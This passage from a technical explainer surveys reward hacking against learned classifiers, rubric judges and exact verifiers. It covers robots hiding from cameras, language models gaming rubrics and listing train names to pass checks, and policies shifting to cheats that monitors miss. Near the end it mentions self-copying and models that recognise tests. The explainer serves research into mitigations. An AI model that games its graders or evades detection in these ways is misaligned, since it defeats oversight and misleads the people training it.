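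Without this gate, the policies learned in simulation to hide from the camera. In the lifting task, the arm dropped the object, but the reward stayed high because the gripper was out of view. In the stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects. The gate withheld the reward in both cases. Policies trained with it did about as well at lifting as policies trained on the true reward, and they reached the best possible performance at stacking. On a walking task, a policy trained on the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models at first did better than one trained on a single model, but it soon deteriorated because none of the models in the ensemble were reliable in the states it reached.

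The gate relies on the reward model being accurate wherever it has labels. It could block reward for the article with twenty headings, but it would still allow reward for loophole articles that resemble the labelled ones. It also withholds reward from good work of an unfamiliar kind. This did little harm in the experiments, because the labelled states came from a policy at every stage of learning, from random movement to mastery. If the labels covered only the starting policy's failures, the gate might block success too. The assumed share of familiar states, η, again had to be chosen by trial, and 0.5 worked best for lifting.

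### Uncertainty-aware success classifiers

Another approach changes how the classifier scores unfamiliar inputs. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *MURAL*, fit the classifier twice for each state s that it has to score, once with s added to the training data as a success and once with s added as a failure. Let p₁ be the probability of success that the first fit gives to s, and p₀ the probability of failure that the second fit gives. The reward is

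$$r(s) = \frac{p_1}{p_1 + p_0}$$

A flexible classifier can fit either label to a state far from all the training data. Both probabilities might be 0.99, which gives a reward of 0.5, whereas an ordinary classifier could have scored the state almost 1. For a state close to many known failures, the fit with the success label might reach only 0.10 while the fit with the failure label reaches 0.99, which gives a reward of 0.09. Fitting two classifiers for every state would be far too slow, so MURAL trains a model that can approximate both fits quickly.

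Li and colleagues designed this reward to encourage exploration. When most states score near zero, the policy seeks out unfamiliar states because they score 0.5. Retraining then adds those states to the failures, which lowers their score. With a fixed classifier, the score would never drop, so an unfamiliar bad article would keep earning 0.5, far more than the 0.02 for an ordinary poor one. A useful article would still score higher, so the bad article would do most damage on requests for which the policy never finds a useful one.

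### Rubric dropout

Many language-model judges score an answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, suspected that policies exploit such judges because the same criteria earn reward at every step. For example, a tidy summary at the top of every answer can satisfy "well-organized" whatever the answer contains. Their method leaves a new random selection of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at every step. The reward uses the same criteria for all answers to the same request, so GRPO can still compare them.

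In one experiment, the language model Qwen3-8B trained on medical requests, writing 16 answers to each. The rubrics for these requests averaged about 30 criteria, and a cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini graded the policy's answers to 1,000 separate medical questions, using rubrics written by physicians. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from another company, graded the same answers, and its grades served as the gold labels.

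Without dropout, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined. The training judge's score on the same answers kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. The table shows how dropout changed the gold score in this run and in a matching run on science questions.

| Criteria left out | Medical, best score | Medical, average over steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
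|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout hardly changed the best medical score. It mainly slowed the decline, which remained large on the science questions. The gold score on those questions fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria left out, compared with 21.5 points with none left out. The reward on the full training rubric stayed almost the same. Leaving out 60% of the criteria lowered the late medical average to 27.7%, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters in a good answer.

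The mathematics suggests why the effect is limited. Let w_k be the weight of criterion k, and δ_k the difference between an answer's mark on it and the group's average mark. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, the answer's lead over its group, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

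Dropout shrinks an answer's average lead by a constant factor, so on average it favours the same answers as the full rubric. It also adds noise, mostly for answers that depend on one criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by 10 on a single criterion and another leads by 1 on each of ten criteria. With f = 0.5, both have an average lead of 5, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first and 1.6 for the second. A trick that satisfies many criteria at once would therefore keep most of its advantage. Yang and colleagues offer this argument as an intuition, not as an established mechanism.

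Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because one copy can keep rewarding a trick while the other is dropped. If half the criteria are dropped independently, two duplicates are both dropped only a quarter of the time. Dropping duplicates together raises this to half the time, and in the experiments it improved the late gold average by a further 0.8 points on medicine and 1.5 on science.

Nearly all these figures come from single runs. Yang and colleagues repeated only one dropout run, with a smaller model on the medical requests, and the two late averages were 26.2% and 23.1%. That difference is larger than the gain from dropout in the medical rows above, so the science results are the stronger evidence.

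### Labelling samples during training

To detect exploitation, people or a trusted judge have to label the policy's outputs throughout the run, because a loophole can be almost absent at the start. If a share s of the outputs exploit a loophole, a random sample of n outputs will include none of them with probability (1 − s)^n. For s = 1% and n = 300, that is about 5%. A 95% chance of sampling at least one example takes about 3/s labels, or about 3,000 if 0.1% of outputs exploit the loophole. The labeller also has to recognise the example as bad.

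Labelling the highest-scoring outputs, as Singh and colleagues did with their robots, can find exploitation with far fewer labels than labelling random outputs. In the running example, the starting policy has a 40% chance of choosing at least one loophole article in a batch of 512, and if it does, a reader who labels only the top ten will find one. Ten random articles would include one just 1% of the time. Over ten batches, a reader with 100 labels has a 99% chance of finding a loophole article by labelling the top scorers, compared with 10% by labelling random articles.

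However, checking only the top-scoring outputs doesn't show how common the loophole is, and it can miss errors that score no higher than good work, such as the wrong-drawer failures in the robot experiment by Luo, Xu and colleagues. A 0-or-1 reward doesn't rank the accepted outputs, so a random sample of them is a better choice. In the running example, loophole articles are about 1% of the articles the classifier accepts at the start, so labeling 300 random accepted articles would find at least one loophole article 95% of the time, compared with 26% for 300 random articles from the full set. A small random sample of all outputs is still necessary to estimate overall quality and to find good work that the classifier rejects.

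A slow decline in quality takes many more labels to detect than a new kind of bad output. It takes about 3,600 yes-or-no labels at each of two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 31% to 28% in the share of outputs labeled good. This assumes separate random samples and the usual 5% significance level. Using the same requests at both checkpoints reduces the number, because differences in difficulty between requests cancel.

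Simple statistics on a policy's outputs can reveal possible exploitation without any labels. A count would have revealed the spread of list-formatted answers in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. In Yang and colleagues' science run without dropout, every answer late in training reached the length limit, and the policy's outputs had become less varied. Such changes don't prove that quality has fallen, but any of them would be a good reason to label a sample.

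### Why a second classifier is a weak check

If a second classifier replaces the labeller, a gap between its scores and the reward can reveal exploitation only where the two classifiers make different mistakes. Classifiers that learned from the same data may have learned the same mistakes. If both reward headings, for example, their scores will agree on every article that exploits this.

Eisenstein and colleagues could observe the effect because they evaluated their policies with two other models. The first was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. On held-out summaries it was right 79.5% of the time, compared with about 71% for the largest models that supplied the reward. The second was PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those preferences. Evaluation with PaLM 2 revealed more cases in which further reinforcement learning had made the policy worse, so the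 larger reward model was not a sufficiently independent check, despite its greater accuracy on ordinary examples.

Training the second classifier on different examples helps less if both classifiers start from the same language model. When Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to select outputs, reward models built on the same language model rated those outputs higher than reward models built on different ones did. The second classifier is more useful when it disagrees with the first, because a growing gap between their scores is a reason to label the disputed outputs, whereas agreement is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

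A judge from a different family, like the one that Yang and colleagues used, is more independent but still fallible. They base their conclusion on the stronger judge's scores falling while the training judge's scores rose. If the stronger judge were too strict by a constant amount, all its scores would be lower, but they would not fall during training for that reason. A bias that grew as the policy's style changed could make them fall, so Yang and colleagues also examined which criteria the training judge was wrongly accepting.

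### Stopping early

An engineer who has gold labels from throughout the run can keep the checkpoint with the best gold score. In the runs without dropout, this would have given a gold score of 31.2% on the medical questions, compared with a late average of 28.2%, and 67.5% on the science questions, compared with 50.4%. Stopping at the peak would therefore have helped more than dropout, which raised the late science average only to 57.4%. Dropout is more useful when nobody can check often enough to find the peak.

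The main cost is labelling. Yang and colleagues' gold judge costs 20 times as much per word as their training judge, so they could afford it for periodic checks but not for every training answer. Human judges spending a minute per output would need 150 hours for 30 checks of 300 outputs each. The engineer also has to save the checkpoints and train for a while past the peak, since a single low score may be noise.

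Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured gold score is a form of best-of-n selection, with that score as the reward. If 30 checkpoints all had a true success rate of 30%, and each was measured with a separate sample of 300 labels, the highest-scoring checkpoint would appear about five percentage points better than it was. Measuring the few leading checkpoints again with fresh labels corrects the estimate.

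Stopping when average performance peaks can still leave too many serious failures. In the idealised run described earlier, when the share of useful articles peaks, loophole articles make up 2.4% of the output, 24 times their starting share. That rate may be acceptable for bad reading suggestions but not for dangerous actions by a robot. In the drawer experiment, successes and wrong-drawer failures rose together, so waiting for success to fall would not have stopped the run. Engineers have to count serious failures separately and set a limit on them before training begins.

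## Would a good enough classifier solve the problem?

Penalties, ensembles and audits are meant to limit the damage from a classifier's mistakes. The alternative is a classifier so accurate that it has no errors worth exploiting. People debated whether that would be enough long before anyone trained language models with learned classifiers as the reward.

### The smiling faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to give very intelligent machines good motives. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned recogniser into more complex machines as their basic source of reward. The recogniser is a reward classifier, and the complex machine is the policy.

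In a 2006 draft book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, asked whether such a classifier would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling person. If so, a powerful enough machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), a message to several mailing lists, Hibbard answered that anyone who can build a superintelligence will also be able to build recognisers that are more accurate than people and "will certainly not be fooled" by such pictures. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard added that Yudkowsky contradicted himself by imagining a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

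The contradiction disappears if we distinguish the policy from the classifier. Even a policy that can distinguish a molecular picture from a person still earns the reward for producing the picture if the classifier accepts it. Hibbard's case therefore depends on his claim that the classifier itself will be good enough.

### Why labels don't settle new cases

In a later essay, *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky objected that labelled examples don't determine how to classify things unlike them. Deciding which of two pictures counts as a smile is a different problem from telling them apart, which is trivial, and many answers fit the same labels.

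Labels for some images don't determine the labels for the rest. For example, there are 16 possible black-and-white images of four pixels, and 2^16, or 65,536, ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. Labeling ten of the images leaves 2^6, or 64, possible divisions, one for each way to label the other six. For images 256 pixels on a side, the total number of possible divisions is 2 raised to the power 2^65,536. The classifier's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others, determines which division it learns among those that fit the labels.

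Yudkowsky argues that this bias may not match what people want, because people can judge a new case by values that never mattered in the old ones. A machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether switching off a brain-damaged patient's life support is murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the question would not have affected how anyone labeled the pictures.

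The counting argument alone doesn't show that a classifier will fail on new inputs. It applies equally to networks that read handwritten digits, and those work well on new digits because their inductive bias suits the task. Hibbard was also right that a network can learn to separate smileys from faces, at least when its training data includes smileys. But the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues found, and the robot that moved a spoon to the back of a person's head, show that a classifier's bias can make it disagree with people on kinds of input that nobody has labelled. Optimisation can lead a policy to produce those inputs.

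Hibbard had already revised his proposal in 2004 so that the recogniser would keep learning, reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognised. This resembles retraining a classifier on fresh labels, which closes loopholes only while the policy can't manufacture the labels. Yudkowsky replied that the revised machine might produce things that merely resemble programmers saying yes.

### A perfect smile detector

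Yudkowsky's other objection applies even if the classifier labels every facial expression as Hibbard would. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work as intended. Once it can alter faces directly, it can earn the same reward by wiring them into permanent smiles.

The classifier makes no mistake here. Smiles stop indicating happiness once something produces them by other means, which is the causal form of Goodhart's law. Greater accuracy can't help, just as perfect predictions of clicks didn't help the reader in the earlier example. Hibbard's recogniser would also use voices and body language, which makes faking harder, but a powerful enough machine could produce these without the happiness too.

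### Is judging easier than producing?

A more recent argument for learned rewards allows for an imperfect classifier. It starts from the fact that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. The classifier can also start from the same language model as the policy, so it need not be less capable. Some learned classifiers, such as spam filters, already hold up against people trying to fool them.

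For a classifier to work well as a reward, confirming that an output is good must be easy, both for typical outputs and for those that training favours. One multiplication is enough to check a proposed factorisation, but accepting a medical answer means being confident that it contains no serious error, which is harder than spotting one. Spam filtering is easier because most senders never see the filter's scores, whereas a policy in training receives a score for every output. The filter's operators also keep updating it, and one unwanted message does little harm.

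A model that can produce good answers is not automatically good at judging them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models trained to reach correct final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws. When one model had to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to claim the proof was correct even when a separate verifier (a program or model that checks whether an output is correct) easily found errors. A classifier built from the same model as the policy may therefore still need a lot of training as a judge.

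### What a stronger judge changed

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much a better judge helps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, with a rubric score as the reward, as in the dropout experiments. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and otherwise identical runs used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model.

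Three much stronger models from different companies graded the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. At checkpoints 25 steps apart, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share that all three models rejected. This share measures how much of the policy's latest apparent progress is false. It probably understates the problem because it counts only unanimous rejections.

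| Subject and training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Share of new credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On the untrained policy's answers, the weaker judge wrongly credited two to four times as many criteria as the stronger one. During training, it gave about seven times as many wrong credits. The two counts define a wrong credit slightly differently, but the comparison suggests that optimisation can widen a moderate difference in accuracy.

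The result also held on an outside test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. Under the weaker judge, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern as the 7-billion-parameter policy.

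However, the stronger judge still made the same kinds of mistakes. In the 53,447 cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, it accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion (36%), treated something unstated as stated (35%), or accepted a related but different claim (29%). These proportions were nearly the same for both judges, so the stronger one seems to have had the same loopholes, though smaller ones.

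The choice of judge also mattered for agents that operate a computer. *SeekJudge* (2026) compares three learned judges with a rule-based check of whether the agent completed its task. Over 75 training steps, the pass rate under CUAJudge rose 25.0 points more than the rule-based pass rate. The difference was 4.2 points for SeekJudge and 2.9 for OS-Themis, which was stricter than the rule-based check throughout.

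### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three expensive judges at every checkpoint is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a diagnostic that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, let it write ten answers to each question, and measure how likely the policy would have been to write those answers without the rubric. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), the *self-internalization gap* is

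$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\big]$$

The gap is normally negative. A gap of −0.1 means that the policy gives each token of these answers, on geometric average, about 90% as much probability without the rubric as with it. The gap closes as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Tricks that merely fool the judge may not close the gap, because seeing the rubric wouldn't necessarily lead the policy to produce them.

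In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so it never indicated that training should stop. The diagnostic can therefore help decide when to stop early, and it takes little compute. But it is unlikely to reveal anything the rubric leaves out, because it compares the policy with the policy's own understanding of the rubric.

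### When the rubric is incomplete

To look for such omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from before and after training, with and without the rubric. With the rubric, the panel preferred the medical policy trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of questions, but without it, the panel preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%.

On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Training under the stronger judge reduced the loss in overall quality to less than half of what it was under the weaker judge in medicine, and to about a fifth in science. Even so, when the panel judged without a rubric, it preferred the untrained policy in all four runs.

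The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was on criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Over training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. With these weights, the rise adds about 13 points to the reward. Failing all the other criteria would have lowered it by only about 4, so a policy could ignore them and still increase its reward overall.

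This is a small version of the perfect smile detector. The judge applies its standard fairly well, but the standard omits something people care about. The evidence is limited, since Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would remove the effect. The judges that worked without a rubric were also language models, with preferences of their own. An obvious next step is to repair defects in rubrics before training starts, as *RubricArmor* (2026) does.

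### Exact rules instead of a learned judge

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends exact rules wherever a program can check the result, because such rules resist manipulation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives two reasons for not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek's researchers had observed policies exploiting these models in large-scale training, and retraining the models takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process.

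DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 512 outputs each, over five million in all, using exact rules to reward correct answers and the required format. The model's accuracy on a mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For the later DeepSeek-R1, the company also used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because the model might learn to exploit them over a longer period. During that stage, its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark judged by another language model, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. These results are good evidence that exact rules can support very long training, but weaker evidence against learned rewards, because the paper *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't compare the two over runs of equal length.

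But even an exact check can test too little. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models descriptions of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and asked for a general rule such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual check confirms that the rule labels every train in the problem correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

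The stricter check from Helff and colleagues renames every train and car, then applies the same answer. A rule about red cars still works, but a list that names train0 fails because train0 no longer exists. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in which check supplied the reward. When the ordinary check supplied it, the model's scores on the two checks separated around step 250 and were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale by step 500. When the stricter check supplied it, the scores did not separate.

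They also tested existing models on 1,000 problems each. GPT-5-nano passed the ordinary check with a shortcut on 368 problems, GPT-5-mini on 83 at its highest effort setting, and GPT-5 on four. The models that, as far as outsiders know, hadn't been trained against exact checks used no shortcuts. But two of the three OLMo models that had been trained this way also used none, and neither did GPT-5-mini at low effort, so such training doesn't always produce the behaviour. The controlled experiment is better evidence of cause, though it covers only one kind of puzzle and one small model.

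Policies can also exploit rewards based on formal proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write programs with machine-checked proofs that they meet a specification. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model had learned to exploit weak specifications. For example, a program that always returns an empty list provably meets a specification that requires only that the output be in ascending order.

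Engineers can look for such gaps before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests the checking programs themselves, for instance to see whether they run only the tests that the policy can see. According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), earlier researchers supplemented exact checks of instructions with a reward model or a language model that judged whether the answer did what the user meant. This takes extra memory and computation during training, and it brings back a classifier that the policy may learn to fool.

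Researchers disagree about how much a gap in the rules matters. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two views. In one, training with exact checks tolerates false positives, and any cheating comes from the starting model. In the other, training amplifies cheating that is rare at first. These views are partly compatible if the first concerns random errors and the second concerns repeatable errors that the starting model already exploits occasionally.

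### A learned verifier that worked

Mathematical proofs in ordinary language have no final number for a program to check. DeepSeek had avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks, but it built one to grade these proofs. Shao and colleagues at the company had experts score a sample of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), then trained a language model to write an analysis of each proof and predict its score.

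This verifier could get the score right while inventing faults, so they trained a second model to check whether the reported faults were real. Adding the second model's output to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the second model, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate.

The policy then trained with the verifier as its reward. It had to write a proof and an assessment of that proof, and apart from a formatting requirement its reward was

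$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m$$

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the policy gave itself, and m is the quality of its assessment. If the verifier rejects a proof (s = 0), a policy that admits the failure with a sound assessment gets 0.24, while one that claims success gets nothing. This rewards candour, but only about faults that the verifier detects. A flawed proof that deceives the verifier can earn the full reward of 1 if the policy also calls it correct.

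As the policy improved, its proofs became harder to judge, so the researchers retrained the verifier on them. To save expert time, they generated many analyses of each proof and used the second model to check the faults these reported. A proof got a low label if enough analyses reported faults that the second model confirmed, and a label of 1 if none did. In the last two rounds this procedure replaced human labels entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

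For the hardest problems, the system wrote and revised many proofs until one passed 64 separate analyses. If each analysis had an independent 10% chance of detecting a flaw, a flawed proof would pass all 64 about 0.1% of the time, but a proof whose flaw the verifier could not detect would always pass. Human experts therefore graded the best proofs. They found that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates.

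These grades come from outside the training loop, so they are strong evidence that a policy trained against a learned verifier can truly improve. Shao and colleagues don't separate the contributions of retraining, the second model and the extensive search, so it's unclear how well a fixed verifier would have done. Proofs are also a favourable case because experts largely agree on what makes one valid.

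Other developers besides DeepSeek use this approach. *QED-Nano* (2026), which describes a much smaller model for writing proofs, compares how well possible graders agree with human marking before using one as the reward. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares training with rule-based and model-based verifiers, and finds that a strong model-based one matters most when answers are hard to check.

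### Where experiments can't yet settle the dispute

These results give some support to Hibbard's confidence in better classifiers, since stronger judges reduced exploitation and retraining a verifier led to proofs that experts accepted. They also support Yudkowsky's point about the perfect smile detector, because policies exploited incomplete rubrics and specifications even when the judge applied them well. In every case, though, someone could examine the outputs afterwards and find the faults, which might not be possible with the machines Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about.

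One difficulty is that some behaviour never occurs in training. If a system has no chance to copy itself onto the internet, it is hard to judge whether it would. Engineers can stage an opportunity, but the result is informative only if the system doesn't recognise the test.

A classifier can penalise only the cheating it detects. Suppose an undetected cheat earns a reward of 1 and a detected one earns −1. A method that the classifier detects 90% of the time earns −0.8 on average, and one that it detects 5% of the time earns 0.9. Training removes the first method and may make the second more common, so the number of detected cheats falls whether the policy has stopped cheating or switched to methods that the classifier usually misses. A better classifier misses fewer methods, but a more capable policy may find more of those that remain.

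Critics of learned rewards also doubt that one can simply make the classifier as capable as the policy. They argue that if the policy pursues its aims through long-range plans, a classifier able to judge those plans would itself have to reason and plan towards good ends, and that nobody knows how to build such a classifier. This argument seems too strong for proofs, where the verifier only has to score accurately and doesn't need good aims. It is more plausible for actions whose value depends on distant consequences, but none of the experiments above tested a classifier on such actions.

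Operators of spam filters see the failures and correct them, so the filters' success doesn't resolve these doubts. That kind of correction isn't possible when the first serious failure is irreversible. There may be no warning in the training record either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves, for the setting it analyses, that even a complete record of training gives no advantage in detecting the errors a verifier accepts. Its proposed correction relies on audits that label some responses as correct or incorrect. If people can't reliably judge a system's outputs, even with help, there is no established source for those labels.
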